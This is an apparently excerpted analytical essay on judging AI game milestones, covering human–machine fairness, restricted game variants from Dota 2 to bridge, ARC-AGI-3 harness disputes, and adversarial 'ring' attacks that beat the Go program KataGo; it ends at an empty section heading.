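A cap on actions doesn't limit reaction time, so organisers who want to limit both need two rules. OpenAI gave its Dota 2 program a 200-millisecond delay, but the AI researcher Mike Cook, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, thought it still interrupted spells in a way that seemed impossible for people. A person reacts in 200 milliseconds when paying attention to the right part of the screen, but a program with a fixed delay can react that quickly to everything it sees.

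### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues start from the idea, common in sport, that a contest is unfair if one side benefits substantially from circumstances that shouldn't affect the game. Which circumstances those are depends on the game. Strength should decide a weightlifting contest, for example, but a chess player shouldn't get an extra rook for being able to lift more. They then list seven ways a person and a program can differ. The table applies these to AlphaStar's games against MaNa in December 2018.

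| Kind of fairness | What it requires | AlphaStar and MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form | AlphaStar had a list covering the whole map. MaNa had one screen at a time. |
| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | AlphaStar gave orders directly and never misclicked. |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | AlphaStar's versions had played for up to 200 years of game time. |
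| Knowledge | The same access to what others have worked out | AlphaStar had trained on a large database of human games. MaNa faced a new opponent each time. |
| Compute | The same computing power | Nobody knows how to measure MaNa's. |
| Psychological | The same exposure to nerves and fatigue | Only MaNa could get tired or anxious. |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the world outside the game | Only MaNa had any. |

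Canaan and colleagues argue from this list that no completely fair contest between a person and a program is possible. They reason that any of these differences can give one side an advantage, and that each is a matter of degree, so a rule can shrink it but not remove it. For instance, a program that plays from the image on the screen still judges distances more exactly than a person and has no blind spot in its vision.

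Organisers can't remove some differences between human and machine players. It's hard to measure how much of a brain's energy goes into a game and how much into keeping the body alive. Programmers could add random errors to imitate nervousness, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

The last premise is that the organisers have no natural place to stop adjusting the contest, whichever side they adjust. If the program can look up openings in a table, perhaps the human should have the table as well, and then a spare board for trying out moves. Eventually the human gets the program itself, and the same algorithm chooses both sides' moves. If the organisers instead bar the program from doing whatever seems like mere calculation, they will rule out everything a computer does, so no win could ever count. The paper concludes that a completely fair opponent would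 have to be practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a human's experiences.

The argument's weak point is the step from "different" to "unfair". The paper defines a difference as unfair only if it shouldn't affect the game. Seeing further ahead should affect a game of chess, and so should experience and steady nerves. Canaan and colleagues note that in contests between people, differences in input and output are usually a question of fairness, while the other five usually count as part of a player's skill. A contest that was fair in all seven respects would need two players with the same abilities and history, which nobody demands of human sport. The argument does show that people haven't agreed which of a machine's advantages count as skill.

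It is mainly an argument against inferring human-level intelligence from winning a game, and it is more convincing on that point. The program that reached Grandmaster could apparently also trap itself inside its own base with buildings it had constructed. Hardly any skilled human does that, so the rank is weaker evidence of good judgement in a program than in a person.

### Fixed conditions

A forecast doesn't need a fair contest, though, because whoever resolves it only has to decide whether the contest met the written conditions. A judge with a log of the game could check that a program saw one screen at a time and took no more than 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, without deciding whether this was fair to MaNa. Canaan and colleagues describe similar rules that Peter Stone and others proposed for football between humans and robots. The robots should not run much faster than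 people can, and may communicate only by sounds that humans can hear. Those limits are somewhat arbitrary, but a referee could enforce them.

This answers the argument when it comes to resolving a question, but it doesn't help much with writing one. A condition that the program's average APM must not exceed its opponent's would have sounded strict in 2016, but AlphaStar would have met it in its second game against MaNa, when its average was 90 below his. To rule out a win by superhuman speed, the question's writer would have had to know when in a game speed matters most. That is a judgement about what makes a contest unfair, and in this case people worked it out only after seeing the replays.

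An informal survey that Korzekwa ran in early 2019 has the same problem. He asked friends and colleagues how many years it would be before a StarCraft II program that received only the pixels on the screen and had "human-level apm and reaction speed" was very clearly better than the best humans. The 20 usable answers had a median of two years. The question fails the clairvoyant's test because "human-level apm" is ambiguous. As Korzekwa himself explained that September, it could mean an average or a peak, in combat or at any time, and with or without repeated keys. He admitted that he hadn't worded his forecasting questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers.

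Another drawback of strict conditions is that developers may never try to meet them. The 2016 survey of AI researchers required a StarCraft program to play from video of the screen, and AlphaStar did not play this way. Canaan and colleagues think this requirement would hold back research on games until computer vision was essentially solved. They also think that when people picture an expert playing, they aren't thinking of the ability to recognise patterns of pixels.

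The right conditions depend on what the reader wants to learn. Korzekwa wanted to know whether AI makes better decisions than people, so he had little interest in wins that came from speed. Huang, a commentator whom Canaan and colleagues cite, took the opposite view of the same games. He thought it was good that AlphaStar had found a strategy that made full use of its advantages, since the research was meant to help with complex real-world problems. A forecast for readers like Huang should set no speed limit.

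### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, whose games wait for the player, avoids most of these difficulties by design. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models, launched this set of 135 puzzle games in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use only five keys, an undo key and a click on a cell. Quick reactions bring no advantage. The games avoid words, numbers and recognisable objects, which limits the advantage of general knowledge. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. (The inputs aren't quite identical, because people see coloured squares and models receive the grid as text.)

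The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a program completes, it is

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the program took and *h* is the human baseline. A program that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs fewer gets slightly more than 100%, up to a cap of 115%. A level that it doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed 100%. A total of 62.7% could therefore mean that a program completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it was as efficient as people on most levels and got stuck on the others.

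To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They had no training, and none saw the same game twice. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, *h* was originally the second-best player's result on each level. After the launch, the foundation changed it to the median result among players who completed the level, because a single lucky run could set the old standard. This change and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

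The restriction to those who completed the level matters more than that change. In the foundation's published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) solved the whole game. Only two of 14 players finished one of these games, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

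"Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 therefore has at least two meanings. A program that matches the median successful player on every level scores 100%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. The average may differ on the semi-private games, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses for its official results. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

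The testers' incentives may have affected the baseline too. They received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, but nothing extra for using few actions. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, so some of them may have tried things out when they could have stopped to think. Idle key presses would make a program look efficient by comparison, much as MaNa's idle clicking made AlphaStar look slow in StarCraft. The models weren't told how they would be scored either, so neither side was deliberately saving actions.

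### What the model remembers

Because the game was turn-based, people had little to argue about over speed or vision, and they argued about memory instead. A language model doesn't by itself keep anything between requests, so the harness has to resend whatever the model needs from earlier turns.

The foundation announced at the launch that its official leaderboard would not use special harnesses. It had found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in one public game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but scored 0% in another game either way. The foundation concluded that a harness can contain its designers' own solutions, which work on the games the designers know and fail on others. The best model at launch scored 0.50% under the official conditions.

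In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness wasn't neutral. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning that the model had produced before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

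François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that a provider offers to all its customers. He saw "a potential parity issue" in running each company's model with different settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

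GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 scores on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from two harnesses that carry forward different information. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives ARC Prize's scores at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

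| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Its lowest score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points above its highest with the Standard harness. One plausible explanation is that, under the Standard harness, the model used much of its extra reasoning to recover what it had already worked out.

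The foundation reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

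The second is the better match for a comparison with people, because the testers in San Francisco could remember their thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to rely on notes. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, taking on average 51.7% fewer actions per level. The foundation also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs, including a maze solver. The foundation doesn't treat that result as comparable with the human tests, because the testers had no such help.

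### Which score settles the question

The gap between the harnesses was publicly disputed as soon as Astra was released. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% result. The foundation called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

Several models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The list doesn't name the harness for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches only the score with the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed a provider adapter to reach 100%.

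The foundation's annual competition applies a third set of conditions, under which entries run without internet access on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. The entry ran an openly available model whose agents recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files as they played. The official leaderboard excludes it because it was built for the benchmark, but it used far less computing power than the leading models do.

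A question written at the launch might have asked whether any model would score at least 85% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard by the end of September 2026. With the best model at 0.50%, a probability of 10% would have seemed reasonable. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 if only the Standard harness counts, and 0.81 if the Provider Adapter also counts. The question names its source, as Metaculus recommends, but the leaderboard's rules changed while the question was open. The writer would have had to specify in advance either what the harness could carry forward or that the leaderboard's rules on the closing date would apply to prevent this ambiguity.

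## Restricted versions of a game

On 11 August 2017, a program built by OpenAI beat the professional player Dendi 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the annual world championship of the video game Dota 2. Dendi had won the title in 2011, but the championship is played by teams of five, and this match was one against one. Whether the program had beaten a world champion at Dota 2 depends on whether the one-on-one game counts as Dota 2.

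A restricted variant is a version of a game with some of its pieces, phases or options removed for both sides. For example, the StarCraft II match that AlphaStar won against MaNa in December 2018 was limited to one of the three races and a single map. By contrast, a handicap keeps the whole game but gives one side a head start, and a new time control changes only how long the players may think.

Three tests help to decide whether a win at a variant should count toward the full game:

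- Do people compete at the variant? If they do, it has recognised experts and known strategies, and a win over those experts is hard to get.
- Does the restriction remove what people thought would be hard for machines?
- Had the human opponents practised the variant? A champion at the full game may be close to a beginner at a version that nobody plays.

The tests of competition and practice show whether the machine mastered the variant. Only the test of difficulty provides much evidence about the full game, so a program can win a genuine contest at the variant without bringing the original milestone any closer.

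### Dota 2, one against one

In Dota 2 each player controls one character, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) points out that some tournaments include one-against-one matches. OpenAI's program played under the standard rules for these matches. In the days before the Dendi match it beat Arteezy, whom OpenAI called a top player, 10–0. It also beat SumaiL, a former world champion and leading solo player, 6–0, although he then won two of three games against the previous day's version.

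So people do compete at the variant, and at least one opponent was an expert at it. But the solo game fails the difficulty test, because it leaves out teamwork and most of the interactions between heroes. OpenAI described the five-player game as "an ocean of complexity" by comparison.

The computing power used in training gives a rough idea of the difference. OpenAI (2018) put the solo program at 8 petaflop/s-days, each equal to one day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. The five-player program that beat the world champions in 2019 used about 770, nearly a hundred times as much, and it still didn't play the full game.

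### Dota 2 with five players and few heroes

The five-player program, OpenAI Five, began with a long list of restrictions. The table shows how the list shrank. Wards are items that reveal part of the map, Roshan is a powerful monster that teams fight for a reward, and couriers carry purchases to the heroes.

| Stage | Heroes available | Other restrictions | Lifted since the stage before | Result |
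|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, amateur teams | The same five for both sides | No wards, Roshan, invisibility, Scan (which detects hidden enemies), summoned units or illusions. Some items missing. Five invulnerable couriers per team. | – | Won most games |
| 5 August 2018, strong players, most of them current or former professionals | 18 | No Scan, summoned units, illusions, Bottle or Divine Rapier (two items). Five invulnerable couriers. | Identical teams, and the bans on wards, Roshan and invisibility | Won 2–1 |
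| 22–23 August 2018, The International | 18, in line-ups chosen by a third party | As above, but with one vulnerable courier | Extra couriers | Lost both games |
| 13 April 2019, OG, the reigning champions | 17 of 117 | No illusions or items that let a player control several units | Bottle and Divine Rapier | Won 2–0 |

OpenAI (2018) disclosed the largest restriction, a limit on heroes, from the start. In its June announcement, it said the limit made the game "very different from how Dota is played at world-elite level", where teams choose from more than a hundred heroes. OpenAI still hoped to beat top professionals at The International that August "subject only to a limited set of heroes".

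Some restrictions that look minor on the list changed the game considerably. Invulnerable couriers brought the program's heroes a steady supply of healing items, so they could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that many observers felt they were watching a different game. OpenAI began training the program with a single courier less than a week before the event, where it lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams, and to a team of Chinese stars.

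OpenAI did not blame the courier for the losses, and one result supports this. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists a private contest on 9 August 2018, when the program still had its extra couriers. It lost two games out of three to Team Secret, a leading professional team, so stronger opponents were apparently enough to beat it.

The hero limit also made the draft easier. Before a game, the teams take turns choosing heroes, and the choice matters because some combinations work well together. In the August 2018 match against strong players, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning the first game at 95% right after the draft. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a weak lineup for OpenAI Five, which estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% and lost.

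With 17 heroes, the number of ways to give five to one team and five to the other is

C(17,5) × C(12,5) = 6,188 × 792 ≈ 4.9 million

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, doubles this figure without explaining why, and notes that a computer can simply check every case. With all 117 heroes the number is about 2.2 × 10¹⁶, or 4.6 billion times as large. The program would have needed another method of drafting, though Irpan thought that researchers could find one.

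OpenAI's two pieces of evidence conflict on how much harder the full game would have been to learn. Berner and colleagues compared short training runs and found that a pool of 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. They suggested that a program could reach a similar level with all 80 in about 20% more training time. But OpenAI had already spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones (OpenAI, 2019). It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. The failed attempt seems the better guide because the short runs stopped long before professional level, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge.

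Nobody holds serious tournaments with only these 17 heroes, so professional teams had little reason to practise that version. After the match, OG's N0tail said that his team would surely win at least one game out of five more, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play fifty. That may have been optimism, but learning over fifty games is what practice at a variant means. (OG also ranked only about eleventh in the world that week, according to Irpan, who thought this hardly mattered because more training would have taken the program past the higher-ranked teams.)

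The 2019 match preserved much more of the game's difficulty than the 2017 one. It kept the teamwork, hidden information and long games, which OpenAI had named as the main challenges. The result is good evidence that similar methods could have mastered the whole game, but the milestone of beating the champions at the version of Dota 2 they normally play remained unmet. OpenAI retired the program from competition when it announced the result.

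### Go on a small board

Go players normally use a board with 19 lines each way, or 361 points. Beginners often learn on a 9x9 board, which has 81. The abstract of *9x9 GO AS BLACK WITH KOMI 7.5* calls the small board "by far easier" for computers. Programs won games against professionals on it years earlier than on the full board.

According to the list of matches kept by computer-go.info, the program MoGo won an even game against Catalin Taranu, a 5-dan professional, on 22 March 2008. MoGo lost the other two games that day. In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-Hsun, who held the top rank of 9-dan. Fuego's *Exhibition Games* describes this as the first even win on the small board against a top-ranked player. Chou won the second game. AlphaGo's first even win over a professional on the full board came in October 2015, more than seven years after MoGo's small-board win.

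The gap nearly disappears under a stricter standard. In June 2011 MyGoFriend won a two-game match against Kim Young Sam, an 8-dan, but Kim won the two extra games they played afterwards. In November 2012 three professionals each beat Zen 2–0. Two years later O Meien, a 9-dan, scored 4½ out of 6 against six programs running on laptops. So less than a year before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui on the full board, a strong professional could still beat most of the programs he faced on the small one. This had changed by 2019, at least for a program trained specially for the small board. *SAI* (2019) reported a 3–0 win over Hayashi Kozo, a 6-dan.

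Results also depended on colour. Black moves first, and White receives extra points, called komi, as compensation. *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010* (Müller 2010) reports that, with a komi of 7½ points, Fuego had won two of its three games against professionals as White and lost all three as Black. Chou thought the best programs would win at least six of ten games against him if they always played White. A question about the small board therefore needs to specify the komi and have each side play both colours equally often.

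The professionals had little experience of serious play on this board, and they learned quickly. At an event in Taiwan in February 2009, whenever a human and MoGo each won at least one game, the human lost the first and won the rest. Chou Ping-Chiang, a 4-dan, was an exception to this inexperience. Müller describes him as apparently a 9x9 specialist in Taiwan, and he had played many games against Fuego, but he still lost one of their two games in Barcelona.

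The small board removes much of what made Go hard for programs, because there are fewer moves to consider and less room for separate fights. Müller uses a game on a 13x13 board to show why the number of fights matters. Fuego misjudged several groups of stones at once, and the errors added up until it estimated about a 60% chance of winning a lost position. At an event in Taipei in June 2011, performance fell steeply as the board grew. MoGoTW, a version of MoGo, won all 20 games against professionals on a 7x7 board, but only 9 of 30 on 9x9. On the full board, four leading programs won two of eight games with a six-stone head start.

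### Poker with two players and fixed bets

Limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes, unlike the no-limit game that Libratus played. Researchers began with two-player limit hold'em because it is far smaller. The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost to the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver in July 2007. A year later, in Las Vegas, it beat a team of professionals with three wins, two losses and a draw.

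Two-player limit hold'em easily passes the tests of competition and practice. People played it for high stakes online, and the opponents in Las Vegas included specialists. But fixed bets remove one of the main difficulties. The limit game has on the order of 10¹⁴ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁶¹ in the two-player no-limit game that researchers used. In January 2015 the Alberta group announced that it had essentially solved the limit game, meaning that a lifetime of play would not be enough to show that its strategy was imperfect. Libratus did not win at two-player no-limit until two years later.

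Adding players creates another problem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can look for an equilibrium strategy, which does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, if the players take turns in each position. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees this, because two opponents can hurt a third player even without meaning to.

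In July 2019 Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. In the main experiment it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 5 big blinds per hundred hands, after a correction for luck. A forecast that a computer would "beat professionals at poker" could therefore be dated to 2008, 2017 or 2019, depending on which version of poker counts. Even Pluribus played a slightly restricted game, because every player started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas players in an ordinary game carry their winnings and losses from one hand to the next.

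### Bridge without the bidding

Bridge has two phases. Two partnerships first bid for the right to set a target, called the contract. One player from the winning side, the declarer, then tries to meet it by playing both their own cards and their partner's, while the other two players defend. In March 2022, the French company NukkAI held a match in Paris between its program NooK and eight world champions that left out the bidding phase.

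NooK and the champions played the same deals separately. Each took the declarer's part against two bridge programs, and the organisers compared the scores. The 800 deals were grouped into 80 sets of ten, and NooK won 67 sets, or 84%. If the two sides had been equally good and the sets were independent, a result like that would happen far less than once in a million contests, which is much stronger statistical evidence than any chess match between a computer and a world champion has provided.

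NooK's result is weak evidence of skill at bridge as a whole, because NooK neither bid nor defended. During the bidding, partners describe their hands to each other in a code of permitted bids, which the opponents may also interpret. The defenders also have to cooperate without seeing each other's cards.

The opponents were experts at playing as declarer, but normally against people. Programs may make different mistakes from human defenders, and NukkAI could run far more practice deals against programs than a champion would ever play. Organisers occasionally hold contests in declarer play alone, and the program GIB finished twelfth of 35 in one during the 1998 world championships. So NooK's result fits a forecast about declarer play, but a forecast that a computer will beat the world champions at bridge requires a match that includes the auction and defence.

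### Handicap Go

Go players even out games between unequal opponents by letting the weaker player put extra stones on the board before the other side's first move. A handicap game keeps all the rules and all 361 points, so it isn't a restricted variant. But a program that wins with nine extra stones has not met the milestone of beating a professional, because the stones are an enormous advantage.

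Unlike the variants above, a handicap measures how far a program is from winning an even game. Taiwan's Ing Foundation offered prizes for Go programs that beat trainee professionals at various handicaps. Programs won the prizes for 17 stones in 1991, for 15 and 13 in 1995, and for 11 in 1997. Nobody claimed the prize for nine stones, or the prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars (over a million US dollars) for winning an even match.

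The table shows the earliest win over a professional that computer-go.info lists for each smaller handicap on the full board.

| Date | Program | Professional | Stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan | 9 |
| 4 September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 8 |
| 14 December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1-dan | 6 |
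| 3 August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6-dan | 5 |
| 17 March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | 4 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan | None |

A win and a loss at different handicaps can bracket a program's strength. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats *n* stones as worth *n* − ½ amateur ranks, and a professional 8-dan as equal to 8⅔ amateur dan. MoGo's win with nine stones suggests a strength of at least 8⅔ − 8½, or about 0.2. On this scale amateur 1-kyu is 0 and 1-dan is 1. Six weeks later Kim gave it seven stones and won both games, which suggests a strength of at most 8⅔ − 6½, or about 2.2. Kim estimated its strength at 2 to 3 dan, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. The bracket is rough because it rests on three games and MoGo had only a quarter as many machines in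 the seven-stone games.

The shrinking handicap showed how much strength Go programs still lacked, but not how soon a new method would supply it. From August 2008 to March 2012, the handicap fell by five stones in 3.6 years. At that rate, the last four would have gone in another 2.9 years, by early 2015, only months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. But the list shows no win over a professional with fewer than four stones between March 2012 and October 2015. A forecaster who looked at the record in the summer of 2015 would have seen no improvement for more than three years, and could reasonably have concluded that an even win was a long way off.

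### Intermediate results and headlines

The best defence of restricted variants is that researchers usually lift the restrictions later. Berner and colleagues describe it as standard engineering practice to start with a simple system and add complexity piece by piece. Canaan and colleagues observe that once a program reaches an important benchmark, later research often tries to reduce the restrictions. They also note that complaints on players' forums led OpenAI to drop most of its restrictions before The International. Go programs moved from small boards to the full board, and poker programs moved from fixed bets to no-limit betting and from two players to six. A published list of restrictions also lets outsiders see how far a project has come, as it did with OpenAI Five during 2018.

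This defence works only if someone later removes the restrictions. In Dota 2, no public match used a pool of more than 18 heroes, so an intermediate result became the final one.

Headlines tend to drop the restriction. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) stated in its first sentence that the program had won at one-on-one matches, and added that the full game has two teams of five. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *OpenAI Bot Defeated The World's Best Dota 2 Player* (2017) mentioned the solo format only in the text, where it also said that "no human player can beat" the program, although players at The International had already beaten it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-backed startup comprehensively defeats world's best Dota 2 gamers* also explained only in the text that the solo game is much easier.

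OpenAI similarly left the 17-hero limit out of its 2019 headline about defeating the world champions, and the abstract of the paper by Berner and colleagues doesn't mention it either. The announcement and the paper both give the number further down. Readers who know Dota 2 would look for it, but someone settling a forecast question might not.

Even a carefully chosen source may not make clear which version of a game counts. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* dates the record to 10 August 2017, for the one-on-one win over SumaiL. The record's full title includes the phrase "standard tournament rules", which is accurate for the one-on-one game but suggests the ordinary five-a-side game. A question that named this record as its source would have resolved as "yes" twenty months before the match with OG. If the question's deadline was the end of 2018, a forecaster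 at 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 if it was resolved using that record, and 0.09 if it was resolved by a judge who required teams of five.

Question writers can avoid most of this by requiring the format the game's main championship uses on the day of the match. For Dota 2, that means five players a side and a draft from the full pool of heroes, and for bridge it means including the auction. Forecasters interested in earlier progress can ask a separate question about each restriction.

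## Weaknesses found after the victory

A program can beat the best humans at the full game, under conditions both sides accepted, and still lose to a trick discovered years later. After AlphaGo's matches, few people expected a human to beat a leading Go program again. Tseng (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, quotes Lee Sedol calling such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". In 2022 the amateur Kellin Pelrine defeated KataGo, a freely available program stronger than AlphaGo.

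"Superhuman" can mean that a program beats the best humans in ordinary play, or that it has no flaw a human could learn to exploit. A match mostly tests the first, because the human plays only a few games against the program and usually plays much as they would against a person.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the two can come apart. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, breaks even against an opponent who mixes the three equally. So does a perfect player, and no number of rounds against that opponent will separate them. But an opponent who notices the habit can always play paper, winning 40% of rounds and losing 30%, a gain of 0.1 per round. Game theorists call this gain exploitability:

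exploitability = (best average result any opponent can get) − (result under perfect play by both sides)

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes this exactly for small games and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs. In a card game example from *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), programs that were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, though that comparison rests on one training run for each.

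### Training an attacker

Go has too many positions for anyone to compute a program's exploitability, but a successful attack gives a lower bound on it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such an attack by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the current position. The search is usually measured in visits per move, each of which typically adds one position. The attacker used a similar network and search, but it trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. Because the attacker would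 learn little from losing every game, they first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attack barely resembled normal Go. When people play, the game ends after both players pass, and they then agree which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo was playing under computer rules, which skip most of that step. The attacker left hopeless stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, and the attacker then passed too and won the count because those stones were still on the board. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. One could object that the attacker had exploited the scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had set it to play by them.

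The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. Training a new attacker against the patched program produced a much more serious attack.

### The ring

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the attacker opened badly, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small group in one quarter of the board that any good player would call dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the attacker slowly enclosed the ring from outside.

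KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189 with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it lost the ring and the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information along connected stones. On a ring, it would not detect that the count had returned to its starting point, so it would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether this is the full explanation, because KataGo solves other problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu answered that KataGo fails specifically when a large ring is present. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports him: changing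 the colour of one stone broke the ring but left the same side winning, and the evaluations of many versions of KataGo changed dramatically.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
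| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had its last chance to win, and it still chose a losing move every time.

The attacker is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, after more than 2,300 games on the Go server KGS. Elo ratings can't describe these results, because the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, and the novice higher still. Exploitability avoids this problem because it measures how far an opponent can score above 0.5, which is what two perfect players would each score with equal numbers of games as Black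 and White. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

### Pelrine's fifteen games

Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the attacker's games and then tried the method himself, without computer help during play. He played on KGS against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on the server and a version of KataGo run by someone outside the project. According to *Human games*, a page of game records published by the team, he won 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring but still lost, because the program had enough points elsewhere.

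If the two players were equal, a given player would win by that much in about one contest in 2,000. The 95% interval for his chance of winning a game starts at 68%. He also won after giving the program three, five and nine extra stones at the start, which no leading professional could hope to do by ordinary means. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the ring against several leading programs.

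Press reports correctly called Pelrine an amateur, but the label understates his skill. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares him to an international master in chess. The trick is simple to describe, but the player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. His skill may be why the method worked so well for him against other programs. But the attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

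His wins don't mean that humans have caught up in ordinary play. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026, but the organisers gave him two extra stones and more time because, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains, people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

### Three defences and their results

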